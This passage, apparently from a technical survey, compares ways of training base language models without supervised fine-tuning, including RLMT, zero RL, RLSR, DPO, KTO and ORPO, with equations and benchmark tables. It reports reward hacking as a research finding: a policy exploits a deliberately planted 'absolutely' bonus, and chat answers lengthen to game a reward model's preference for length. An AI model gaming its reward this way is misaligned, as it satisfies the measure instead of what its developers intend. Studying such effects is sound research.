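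The advantage over the instruction-tuned models on chat benchmarks did not extend to every test. Llama trained without a warm-up scored 56.2 on a test of general knowledge, against 70.0 for Meta's version, and it was also worse at following precise instructions. Language models judged the chat benchmarks, and they may share some of the reward model's preferences. The team also ran a blind human evaluation on 50 prompts, but it tested the Llama model trained with a warm-up.

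The warm-up raised the final chat score by 19.8 points for Llama and 5.7 for Qwen. This fits the coverage account, because Llama started with a lower score and had more to gain from examples. But the warm-up also trained both models on outputs from a much stronger one, and Llama might have narrowed the gap in a run longer than 120 steps. In creative writing, examples mattered more than reinforcement learning, with Llama scoring 75.1 after the warm-up alone and 49.0 after reinforcement learning alone.

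The choice of algorithm mattered far more without a warm-up. Bhaskar and colleagues also tried PPO, and a version of DPO that samples answers from the starting model once and pairs them by reward-model score. These are the chat scores:

| Algorithm | Llama, no warm-up | Llama, warm-up | Qwen, no warm-up | Qwen, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.6 | 35.4 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| PPO | 13.4 | 25.2 | −19.4 | 29.4 |
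| DPO | −21.1 | 21.7 | 3.7 | 25.7 |

If good answers were rare, DPO would be expected to do poorly from the base models, as it did. All its pairs came from the base model, so it never trained on the better answers that a partly trained policy could have generated. The rarity of good answers does not explain why PPO barely improved Qwen, which started out better, yet worked on Llama.

Several further tests, all on models with a warm-up, show how much the results depend on the reward model. With ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, reinforcement learning raised Llama's chat score from 11.5 to only 14.8. Even with the usual reward model, Llama's score on IFEval fell from 56.0 to 36.4. The team attributes the drop to the reward model's difficulty in detecting whether a response follows instructions such as avoiding commas.

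In another test, the researchers deliberately added a flaw to the reward, a bonus for any response containing the word "absolutely". The word appeared in 1% of the planning model's responses at first and in 96% after 70 steps. At the starting rate, about 8% of groups of eight responses would contain it. A policy must sample a response that triggers an error before it can learn to exploit the error, but evidently such responses can be rare at first.

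RLMT's base-model runs used no example answers as training targets, and the policy received only prompts and scores. The reward model was trained on comparisons between written answers, so human judgments still shaped the result.

### Mixing chat with mathematics

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), a Tencent team separate from the one behind *SimpleRL-Zoo*, found in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* that training on chat alone could break down. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on a mix of about 179,000 mathematics questions, 126,000 science and technical questions and 36,000 general prompts. A verifier scored responses to questions with known answers as 1 or −1, and a reward model built from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored responses to general prompts between −5 and 5.

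In early runs, answers to general prompts grew longer while the reasoning before them hardly changed, which suggested that the policy was exploiting a preference for length. The team added two penalties on general prompts:

- If the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning, a penalty grows steadily with the gap, reaching 1 at 2,048 tokens.
- If the answer is longer than 1,024 tokens, it costs 0.00025 per token, up to about 1.

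The team doubled the sum of the two penalties. An answer of 1,580 tokens after 300 tokens of reasoning would lose about 1.8 points, while the same answer after 1,100 tokens of reasoning would lose only 0.8. The model could gain that point by padding its reasoning, so the longer reasoning that the team observed is weak evidence of more careful thought.

They also began with a limit of 2,048 tokens and gradually raised it to 24,576 to prevent sudden jumps in length. Even with the length penalties, an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on general prompts began to write abnormally long text after about 50 steps, and the team stopped the run at around step 150. The mixed runs lasted up to about 700 steps.

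The team believes that reasoning learned from mathematics carried over to general tasks. A simpler explanation is that the mixed runs used the exploitable reward less. General prompts made up about 11% of the data, so if the team sampled in proportion, 700 mixed steps would include the equivalent of about 74 steps on general prompts, half as many as in the run they abandoned.

The mixture did improve chat. After 450 steps, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.8 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, compared with 71.5 for a copy trained only on questions with known answers. Its mathematics score was about the same. The fully trained models also beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions on most tests:

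| Test | 8B, zero RL | 8B, Alibaba | 14B, zero RL | 14B, Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 46.0 | 29.1 | 59.7 | 31.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.2 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 86.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 61.9 | 54.6 | 65.0 | 63.6 |
| WritingBench | 7.7 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 7.2 |

This comparison favors the zero-RL models, which reasoned before answering. Zeng and colleagues at Tencent turned off the reasoning mode in Alibaba's models, on the grounds that those models had learned it from much larger ones. The team also did not train a version with an SFT warm-up, so the scores show that zero RL can produce a good chat model, but not what SFT would have added.

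The policy was not trained to imitate example answers, but some of its prompts contained them. The general prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. When a prompt came from the middle of a conversation, the team kept the earlier turns, including ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could show a base model how an assistant responds, much as worked examples in a prompt do.

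### Example answers used as a reward

RLSR, a method from Inflection AI, uses example answers openly but does not train the model to reproduce them. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, have the model write eight answers to each prompt and reward each one for its similarity in meaning to the example. An embedding model, $E$, turns a text into a list of numbers. The reward for an answer $y$, given an example $y^*$, is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

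$$r=\frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\|E(y)\|\,\|E(y^*)\|}.$$

Giving the reward model a good example answer to compare each output with avoids part of the problem with base-model text. But a good output that takes a different approach may score poorly.

The starting models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. The setup description also mentions adopting their instruction-tuned variants "for consistency in prompt formatting", which probably refers only to the chat templates. The starting scores support this interpretation, since Llama began at 18.0% on IFEval, whereas Bhaskar's team measured 75.6% for Meta's instruction-tuned version.

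Wang and colleagues at Inflection AI trained on 100,000 examples from each of two datasets, Infinity and Tülu. These are win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, with the Infinity examples and the larger of two embedding models:

| Training | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| SFT | 14.9% | 21.0% | 37.1% |
| RLSR | 10.8% | 30.4% | 42.2% |
| SFT, then RLSR | 30.5% | 31.9% | 46.5% |

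Both Qwen models learned more from the similarity reward than from SFT on the same examples, while Llama learned less. Adding SFT before RLSR raised Llama's score by 19.7 points but Qwen-7B's by only 1.5, a contrast similar to RLMT's. With the Tülu examples, however, adding SFT first raised each score by about 3.3 points, so the pattern may depend on the data as much as on the model.

Llama improved partly by learning to stop generating. Its outputs on AlpacaEval were 15 to 24 times as long before RLSR as after it. The similarity reward improved Llama's ability to follow explicit instructions only after SFT. On IFEval, with the Tülu examples and the larger embedding model, RLSR alone lowered the base model's score from 18.0% to 13.7%. SFT alone raised it to 58.4%, and RLSR after SFT raised it further, to 65.8%.

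## DPO and KTO without supervised fine-tuning

RLSR turns written answers into a reward, but the model still has to generate its own attempts. DPO and KTO train directly on a fixed set of answers, so a base model can learn from a good answer it would almost never produce. Coverage still matters, but in a different way, because both methods measure progress relative to the base model's probabilities, and when training makes a bad answer less likely, those probabilities influence what the model writes instead.

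### What the DPO loss rewards

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

They then assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss on that pair is

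$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Each log-ratio measures how far an answer has moved from its probability under the reference policy, and the loss depends only on the gap between the two.

Suppose that under the reference, the preferred answer has a probability of 20% and the rejected one 10%. With $\beta=0.1$, these two outcomes of training have the same loss:

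| | Preferred | Rejected | Everything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.616 |
| Outcome B | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.616 |

In both outcomes, the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one rise fivefold. But in outcome B, the preferred answer loses half its probability, and 19 percentage points move to answers outside the pair. The loss function does not restrict what those answers are. Song and colleagues illustrated this weakness of offline training with a third, unseen answer.

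The gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are $\beta$ times the two log-ratios. Each update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with equal weight. The weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap widens, but slowly. At $\beta=0.1$, it reaches 0.1 only when the odds of the preferred answer have grown about 3.5 billion times. For a 100-token answer that is a factor of only about 1.25 per token, so training can get there, and it can move the model a long way before the push fades.

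### How the preferred answer loses probability

The gradient pushes toward a higher probability for the preferred answer, so outcome B needs explanation. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement, where the loss improves while the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls. The paper calls the displacement benign if the probability shifts to equally good answers and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

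They produced this fall in the preferred reply's probability in about the simplest setting possible. They asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, chose a preferred and a rejected one-word reply, and ran DPO for 100 steps on that single prompt. They did this both after a short round of SFT and directly on base models. The table gives the preferred word's probability before and after its largest fall during training, averaged over runs with different prompts.

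| Model | Preferred over rejected | After SFT | From the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 |

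Displacement happened without SFT, but it wasn't consistently worse. In four of the six cases, the preferred response's probability fell less when training started from the base model, and fewer of the base-model cases were catastrophic. When OLMo learned after SFT to prefer "No" to "Never", much of the probability went to "Yes". When the Llama base model learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability went to "certain", which is harmless. The falls are measured from the peak probability, not the starting one. In the OLMo base model, for example, "Yes" began near zero and gained nearly all its probability within five steps before losing some again.

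This happens because of how a language model scores words. The model summarizes the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of that list and the word's own vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. In an invented example, "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −0.5) for "Yes". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0, −1), because the negative meaning they share cancels. Moving the hidden embedding in that direction lowers the score of "Never", leaves the score of "No" unchanged and raises the score of "Yes".

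Training also adjusts the word vectors, which directly raises the probability of "No". Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stays fixed, DPO training on a single preference pair never lowers the probability of a preferred one-word answer, so any drop comes from changes to the hidden embedding.

For longer answers, they measure the similarity of a pair with the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity):

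$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings along the preferred and rejected answers. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, groups with higher scores lost more probability on their preferred answers, without exception. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers gained. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the preferred one.

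Displacement can also harm a model that has been through SFT, so keeping the SFT stage isn't enough to avoid it. Razin and colleagues tried to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely in order to favor another.

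### The squeezing effect

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland (2024) with identifying a "squeezing effect" in DPO and treats likelihood displacement as another name for it. But Razin and colleagues mainly attribute likelihood displacement to preference pairs whose answers are too similar, while the squeezing effect comes from lowering the probability of an answer that was already unlikely.

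When a gradient step lowers the log-probability of one next token, it raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most. Suppose a base model is partway through a rejected answer, and training pushes down the token that comes next in it:

| Next token | Before | After one large step |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new message from the user | 70% | 80.6% |
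| A better continuation of the answer | 25% | 18.3% |
| The token in the rejected answer | 5% | 1.1% |

The rejected token could lose at most 5 points, but the better continuation lost 6.7 and the new user message gained 10.6. At the first word of an answer, the upward push on the preferred answer would offset this. But once the answers diverge, the model conditions on different text in each, and the loss pushes only downwards along the rejected answer.

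*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this squeezing effect to explain why DPO often works better on answers sampled from the model itself, since the rejected answers are then less improbable. It proposes an extra training step before DPO that makes the rejected answers more likely, and reports that the probabilities of other answers then decay more slowly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, likewise traces the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already ranks low.

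A base model trained on other models' answers is close to the worst case for squeezing. The rejected answers are improbable, and the most likely alternative may be more requests or an imaginary dialogue. I infer this from the mechanism, but it predicts the specific kind of text that DPO produces when developers skip SFT.

Squeezing can't explain the result of the refusal experiment, because the model had written the rejected answers itself. Similarity between answers therefore seems to be a separate cause. Removing the downward push altogether may not be wise. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward and downward pushes and suggests that the downward one may help DPO generalize better than SFT.

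### What the original DPO paper recommends

Rafailov and colleagues did not propose running DPO on an untouched base model. In their procedure, a developer samples pairs of answers from the reference policy, has people label them, and then trains on the labels. In practice, most developers reuse public preference data instead, which someone usually sampled from an SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues therefore advise using that SFT model as the reference if it is available. If it isn't, they advise making a substitute by training on the preferred answers in the dataset:

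$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

Training a substitute reference model on the preferred answers is a form of SFT. It is meant to reduce the mismatch between the reference that DPO uses and the unknown model that produced the answers. Skipping it breaks an assumption of the method, so a poor result is then only weak evidence against DPO as its inventors meant it to work. This training uses only the preferred answers, whereas the remedy for squeezing also makes the rejected answers more likely.

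### How the KTO loss differs

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. For a single answer, let

$$r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The loss is $\lambda_D-\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))$ if the answer is desirable and $\lambda_U-\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))$ if it is undesirable. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are normally 1. The reference point $z_0$ stands for the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference policy.

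Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require slow sampling, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each question in a small batch with the answer to a different question and averaging the log-ratios. If the average is negative, they use zero. When KTO follows SFT on the same desirable answers, a developer can set $z_0$ to zero. Without SFT, the estimate is necessary because a base model that learns to write like an assistant makes answers to every question more likely, including the mismatched ones.

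At the very start of training, KTO and DPO push in the same direction. If a developer splits a preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example, KTO raises one and lowers the other with equal weight, as DPO does. The two methods diverge later, because KTO's loss depends on how far each answer has moved, not just on the gap. Here are two possible outcomes for a pair of long answers, with $\beta=0.1$ and $z_0=0$:

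| | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | DPO loss | KTO loss, both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Preferred rises | 20 | −10 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Both fall | −50 | −80 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

DPO's loss is equally low in both outcomes. KTO's loss barely improves when both answers fall, so there is little to gain from displacement.

KTO also weakens its push on rejected answers sooner than DPO does. Once a rejected answer has a log-ratio of −50, KTO pushes it down less than 3% as hard as it did at the start. If both answers in a DPO pair have fallen to −50, the gap between their log-ratios is still zero, so DPO pushes as hard as it did at the start. This difference could make squeezing much milder under KTO, though Razin and colleagues left KTO to future work. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO still lowers the probabilities of both desirable and undesirable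 answers relative to the reference if the learning rate is too high. KTO then does little to raise the probability of a desirable answer that has fallen a long way, because its upward push has weakened too.

### KTO and DPO on Pythia and Llama

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested DPO and KTO with and without SFT on Pythia base models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and on the original Llama base models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. They trained on three combined datasets of human feedback: Anthropic's on helpfulness and harmlessness, OpenAssistant, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. GPT-4 judged whether each model's answer was more helpful, harmless and concise than the answer SFT would have used as its target. People wrote many of those targets, so winning half the comparisons was hard.

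Among the Llama models, KTO alone did better than DPO alone at every size, with statistically significant differences at 7 and 30 billion parameters. KTO alone also matched SFT followed by DPO. At 13 and 30 billion parameters it was competitive with SFT followed by KTO, and no other method tested could skip SFT in this way. Models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, and their answers became much longer.

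KTO and DPO did not differ significantly on Pythia models of any size. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the difference appears only above some minimum model capacity. But Llama 7B showed a clear difference and the larger Pythia 12B did not, so capacity can't just mean the number of parameters. The quality of pre-training probably matters as well. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, preference training also added almost nothing to SFT alone, so there was little effect to compare.

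If anything, the settings in these comparisons favored DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate for every method, although they found that KTO usually works best at two to ten times DPO's best rate.

They also report scores for Llama-3 8B, a stronger base model, trained on UltraFeedback with settings tuned for each route:

| Training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
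|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then KTO | 10.59 | 65.15 | 60.20 |
| KTO only | 11.25 | 65.26 | 57.92 |

SFT made little difference here apart from about two points on grade-school mathematics. This model has far fewer than the 13 billion parameters that KTO seemed to need in the original Llama family, which again suggests that a base model's quality matters more than its size.

DPO from a base model doesn't always fail badly. In a separate test on Mistral-7B with the OpenAssistant data, apparently without SFT, DPO won 60.0% of comparisons with the SFT targets and KTO won 65.2%. The 90% confidence intervals, about ±3.7 points each, overlap.

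### Mistral-7B with and without SFT

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison on Mistral-7B. They started from the base model and from an SFT model trained on UltraChat, a set of 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They trained both on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one epoch, with the same learning rate throughout. Besides DPO and KTO, they tested IPO, which replaces DPO's logarithm with a squared error around a target gap, and CPO, which drops the reference policy and adds the SFT loss on preferred answers.

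Skipping SFT hurt DPO and IPO on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores replies to 160 questions. Both finished below the model trained with SFT alone, while KTO and CPO without SFT scored about as well as that model. Results on other benchmarks were nearly the opposite. Each table cell gives the score with SFT, then the score without it, in percent. The reasoning column averages seven tests.

| Method | Reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
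|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.3, 70.6 | 30.6, 36.0 | 59.9, 63.1 | 44.8, 51.2 |
| IPO | 67.2, 70.7 | 31.3, 19.9 | 59.9, 62.4 | 41.4, 52.3 |
| CPO | 67.1, 69.1 | 27.9, 34.2 | 59.1, 62.6 | 45.1, 50.0 |
| KTO | 68.8, 71.1 | 34.7, 42.2 | 59.5, 62.3 | 45.9, 53.0 |

(The 68.3 for DPO is the average of its seven reasoning scores, since the average printed in the paper, 65.64, doesn't match them.)

Skipping SFT improved every score except IPO's on GSM8K. SFT on UltraChat may have weakened abilities the base model already had, so the higher scores do not show that preference training taught the base model more. The SFT model on its own scored 26.8% on GSM8K and 60.9% on MMLU, below nearly every model that skipped SFT, but Saeidi and colleagues do not give scores for the untouched base model. Most of these tests are scored by comparing the probabilities of listed answers, and most prompts include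 worked examples, so a model can do well without behaving like an assistant.

On MT-Bench, DPO and IPO did poorly without SFT, while KTO and CPO did better. The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the gap between preferred and rejected answers. KTO's loss also depends on how far each answer's probability has moved, and CPO's directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer. We would expect this split if displacement caused the poor scores, but the comparison covers only four methods, one base model and one judge. CPO also doesn't really skip SFT, because its loss includes the SFT loss.

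### Does answer length explain it?

Ethayarajh and colleagues tentatively suggest that KTO can work without SFT because it keeps average answer length roughly the same, while DPO makes answers much longer. This describes DPO's failure well but doesn't explain why DPO lengthens answers and KTO doesn't.

GPT-4 also had instructions to consider conciseness, so an answer with one good paragraph followed by an imaginary conversation would lose on both content and length. A simple test would be to cut each DPO answer after the first reply and have GPT-4 judge again. If DPO then matched KTO, its main problem would be failing to stop.

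The Mistral results give this idea some support. On tests that did not require the models to write an answer and stop, DPO and KTO without SFT differed by about half a point on reasoning, less than a point on MMLU and less than two points on TruthfulQA. The DPO model had evidently not lost much knowledge, even though its chat replies were poor. On GSM8K, where the model has to write a solution, KTO led by 6.1 points without SFT and 4.1 with it, so much of its lead did not come from skipping SFT.

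One possible cause is how training affects the marker that ends a text. SFT makes this marker more likely after every example answer. A preference loss makes it more likely after preferred answers but less likely after rejected ones, so a base model gets conflicting signals about when to stop. KTO starts with the same conflict, but its push against rejected answers weakens sooner. Whether or not this is the cause, length is an incomplete explanation. KTO alone performed as well as SFT plus KTO only in the two largest Llama models, so the smaller ones presumably lacked something besides the ability to stop.

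A judge's bias toward short answers is also unlikely to explain the success of KTO alone on Llama-3 8B, because that version of AlpacaEval adjusts for length.

### What the loss explains and what coverage explains

The KTO and DPO models started from the same base models and learned from the same feedback, so a difference in coverage can't explain why the DPO models rambled and the KTO models didn't. The cause must be either the loss itself or how well the training settings suited each loss, and the learning rate did not favor KTO.

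It is less certain which feature of the loss matters. KTO can also do much better than DPO after SFT. Starting from an SFT version of Mistral-7B, it scored 53.5% on GSM8K, while DPO scored 40.0%. When Ethayarajh and colleagues changed KTO's value function to the logarithmic shape that DPO uses, the score fell to 42.5%. The changed version still pushes rejected answers down less once they are unlikely, and pushes preferred answers up more when their probability has fallen. But it loses KTO's tendency to ignore examples that the model gets badly wrong, some of which may be mislabeled. Most of KTO's advantage in that test therefore seems to have come from tolerating noisy feedback. Protection against displacement may matter more when training starts from a base model, but testing this would require the same comparison without SFT.

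Coverage better explains why base models differ under the same loss. With KTO, the larger Llama models and Llama-3 8B did not need SFT, but the smaller models still did.

DPO is also sensitive to the starting probabilities when feedback conflicts. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal DPO policy multiplies the reference odds of A over B by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference makes B more than 58 times as likely as A, the optimal policy still produces B more often, even though most people prefer A. For 100-token answers, B reaches that ratio if its tokens are on average about 4% more likely than A's. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that in such a case KTO's update still shifts the odds towards A. SFT on answers like A would help DPO by raising A's starting odds.

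The chat experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues, which used more recent base models, also point to coverage as the explanation. Their DPO pairs came from the starting model, which removes the mismatch that worried Rafailov and colleagues, but DPO still gained far more from a warm-up than GRPO did.

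## ORPO and other methods that merge the two stages

Running DPO or KTO on a base model replaces the SFT loss with a preference loss. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) keeps both losses and minimizes their weighted sum in a single training run. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) introduced the method after finding that SFT on good answers also makes bad answers more likely.

### What SFT does to rejected answers

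Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small base model from Meta, on only the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The log-probabilities of the rejected answers rose too, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the preferred ones.

The SFT loss has no term for the rejected answer. The chosen and rejected answers reply to the same message in the same format, so teaching a base model to write replies tends to make both more likely. Suppose 5% of a base model's continuations are good replies and 5% are bad ones. If SFT raises the total share of replies to 90%, good replies might rise to 55% and bad ones to 35%, which would make bad replies seven times as common as before.

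Hong and colleagues concluded that SFT is still necessary to adapt a base model to dialogue, but that adding a small penalty on rejected answers during SFT could replace the separate preference stage.

### The loss and its gradient

ORPO averages over tokens, so that long and short answers are comparable. For an answer $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, let

$$P_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|},\qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

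The loss on a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The first term is the SFT loss per token. The second falls as the odds of the preferred answer grow relative to those of the rejected one, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The loss uses no reference policy, so the base model matters only as the starting point.

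Suppose $P$ is 0.30 for the preferred answer and 0.25 for the rejected one, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The SFT term is $-\log 0.30$, or 1.204. The odds are 0.429 and 0.333, which gives a preference term of 0.575, or 0.058 after multiplying by $\lambda$. The SFT term therefore makes up about 95% of the loss.

Training moves the model in the opposite direction to the gradient. For the preference term, before weighting, that direction is

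$$\delta\left[\frac{\nabla\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\nabla\log P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right],\qquad \delta=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}.$$

In the example, $\delta$ is about 0.44. After weighting, the preference term pushes $\log P$ up for the preferred answer and down for the rejected one, each with a weight of about 0.06. The SFT term adds 1 to the upward weight, making the upward push about 18 times as strong as the downward one. DPO pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down with equal weight.

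The SFT term also penalizes likelihood displacement. If the two probabilities fell to 0.10 and 0.02, the unweighted preference term would improve from 0.575 to 0.169 because the gap between the answers would widen. But the SFT term would rise from 1.204 to 2.303, and the total loss would nearly double.

The denominators in the gradient strengthen the push when an answer's probability is high, since $1/(1-P)$ is 1.1 when $P$ is 0.1 and 10 when $P$ is 0.9. Hong and colleagues write the opposite. The factor $\delta$ also shrinks as the rejected answer becomes less likely. If $P$ for the rejected answer in the example were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the downward push would be about a fifth as strong. This weaker push should reduce the squeezing effect.

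### Why odds instead of probabilities

Hong and colleagues considered a simpler penalty based on the ratio of the two probabilities, but argue that it would suppress rejected answers too strongly in a model that is still learning to write replies. Suppose $P$ for the preferred answer is 0.80 and training continues until the logarithm of the ratio reaches 2. The rejected answer's $P$ then has to fall to 0.11 with a probability ratio, but only to 0.35 with an odds ratio.

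They also trained a model with each version under the same settings. With the probability ratio, the log-probability of rejected answers quickly fell below −4, which corresponds to an average token probability under 2%. With the odds ratio, it fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit.

The advantage of odds is smaller at lower probabilities. If $P$ for the preferred answer is 0.30, the two targets for the rejected answer are 0.041 and 0.055. The advantage also depends on averaging over tokens. The full probability of a 100-token answer with an average token probability of 0.30 is about $10^{-52}$. When probabilities are this small, they are practically equal to the odds, so the choice between them would make no difference.

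### How strong the penalty should be

Hong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with three values of $\lambda$. At 0.1, preferred answers became more likely, but rejected answers stayed nearly as likely as the preferred ones and did not become less likely. At 0.5, preferred answers became more likely and rejected answers less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely, with a larger drop for rejected answers. A strong enough penalty can therefore cause displacement again despite the SFT term.

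On MT-Bench, the model trained with $\lambda=1.0$ did worse than the one trained with $\lambda=0.1$ on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better on humanities and role-play. The team used $\lambda=0.1$ for its main Mistral models. At that setting, ORPO behaves much like ordinary SFT on the preferred answers.

### Results and baselines

Hong and colleagues trained three larger base models on UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval 1.0 score is the percentage of a model's answers that a judge prefers to those from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a version of GPT-4 as the comparison model instead.

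| Model | AlpacaEval 1.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B), SFT | 48.37 | 0.11 |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.63 | 0.78 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.80 | 6.35 |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B (Meta's own version) | 71.34 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2 7B, ORPO | 81.26 | 9.44 |
| Zephyr β (Mistral-7B, SFT then DPO) | 90.60 | 10.99 |
| Mistral-ORPO-α | 87.92 | 11.33 |
| Mistral-ORPO-β | 91.41 | 12.20 |

ORPO's large lead in the Phi-2 comparison is over very weak baselines. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions, so a score of 0.11% is about one win. The training schedules also differed. The SFT model trained for one epoch and the DPO model for up to three more, and the best DPO checkpoint usually came after the first or second. ORPO could train for up to ten epochs, and the team kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss, so the ORPO model may have seen the preferred answers many more times.

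The learning rate may also have hurt DPO. Hong and colleagues used 0.000005 for their DPO baseline, five times the highest rate that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) later tried in *SimPO*. Meng and colleagues tuned DPO and other preference methods with rates between 0.0000003 and 0.000001, and found that the choice greatly affected performance.

Hong and colleagues could not evaluate the output of their Llama-2 SFT model or of the DPO model trained from it. They take this as evidence that ORPO can learn quickly from limited data. A fault in the baseline's training seems a more likely explanation, since Ethayarajh and colleagues got usable models from SFT on the original Llama 7B.

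The experiments with smaller OPT models are more informative, because every method produced usable models from the same base model and data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a reward model scored ORPO's answer higher.

| Base model | Anthropic data, against SFT | Anthropic data, against DPO | UltraFeedback, against SFT | UltraFeedback, against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 84.0 | 41.7 | 73.2 | 48.8 |
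| OPT-350M | 82.7 | 49.4 | 80.5 | 50.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 | 69.4 | 57.8 |

ORPO clearly beat SFT alone, but it beat DPO by a wide margin only at the largest model size. The difference in training length could also account for some of this, and the judge was a small model trained on the same kind of preference data.

### The comparison with Zephyr

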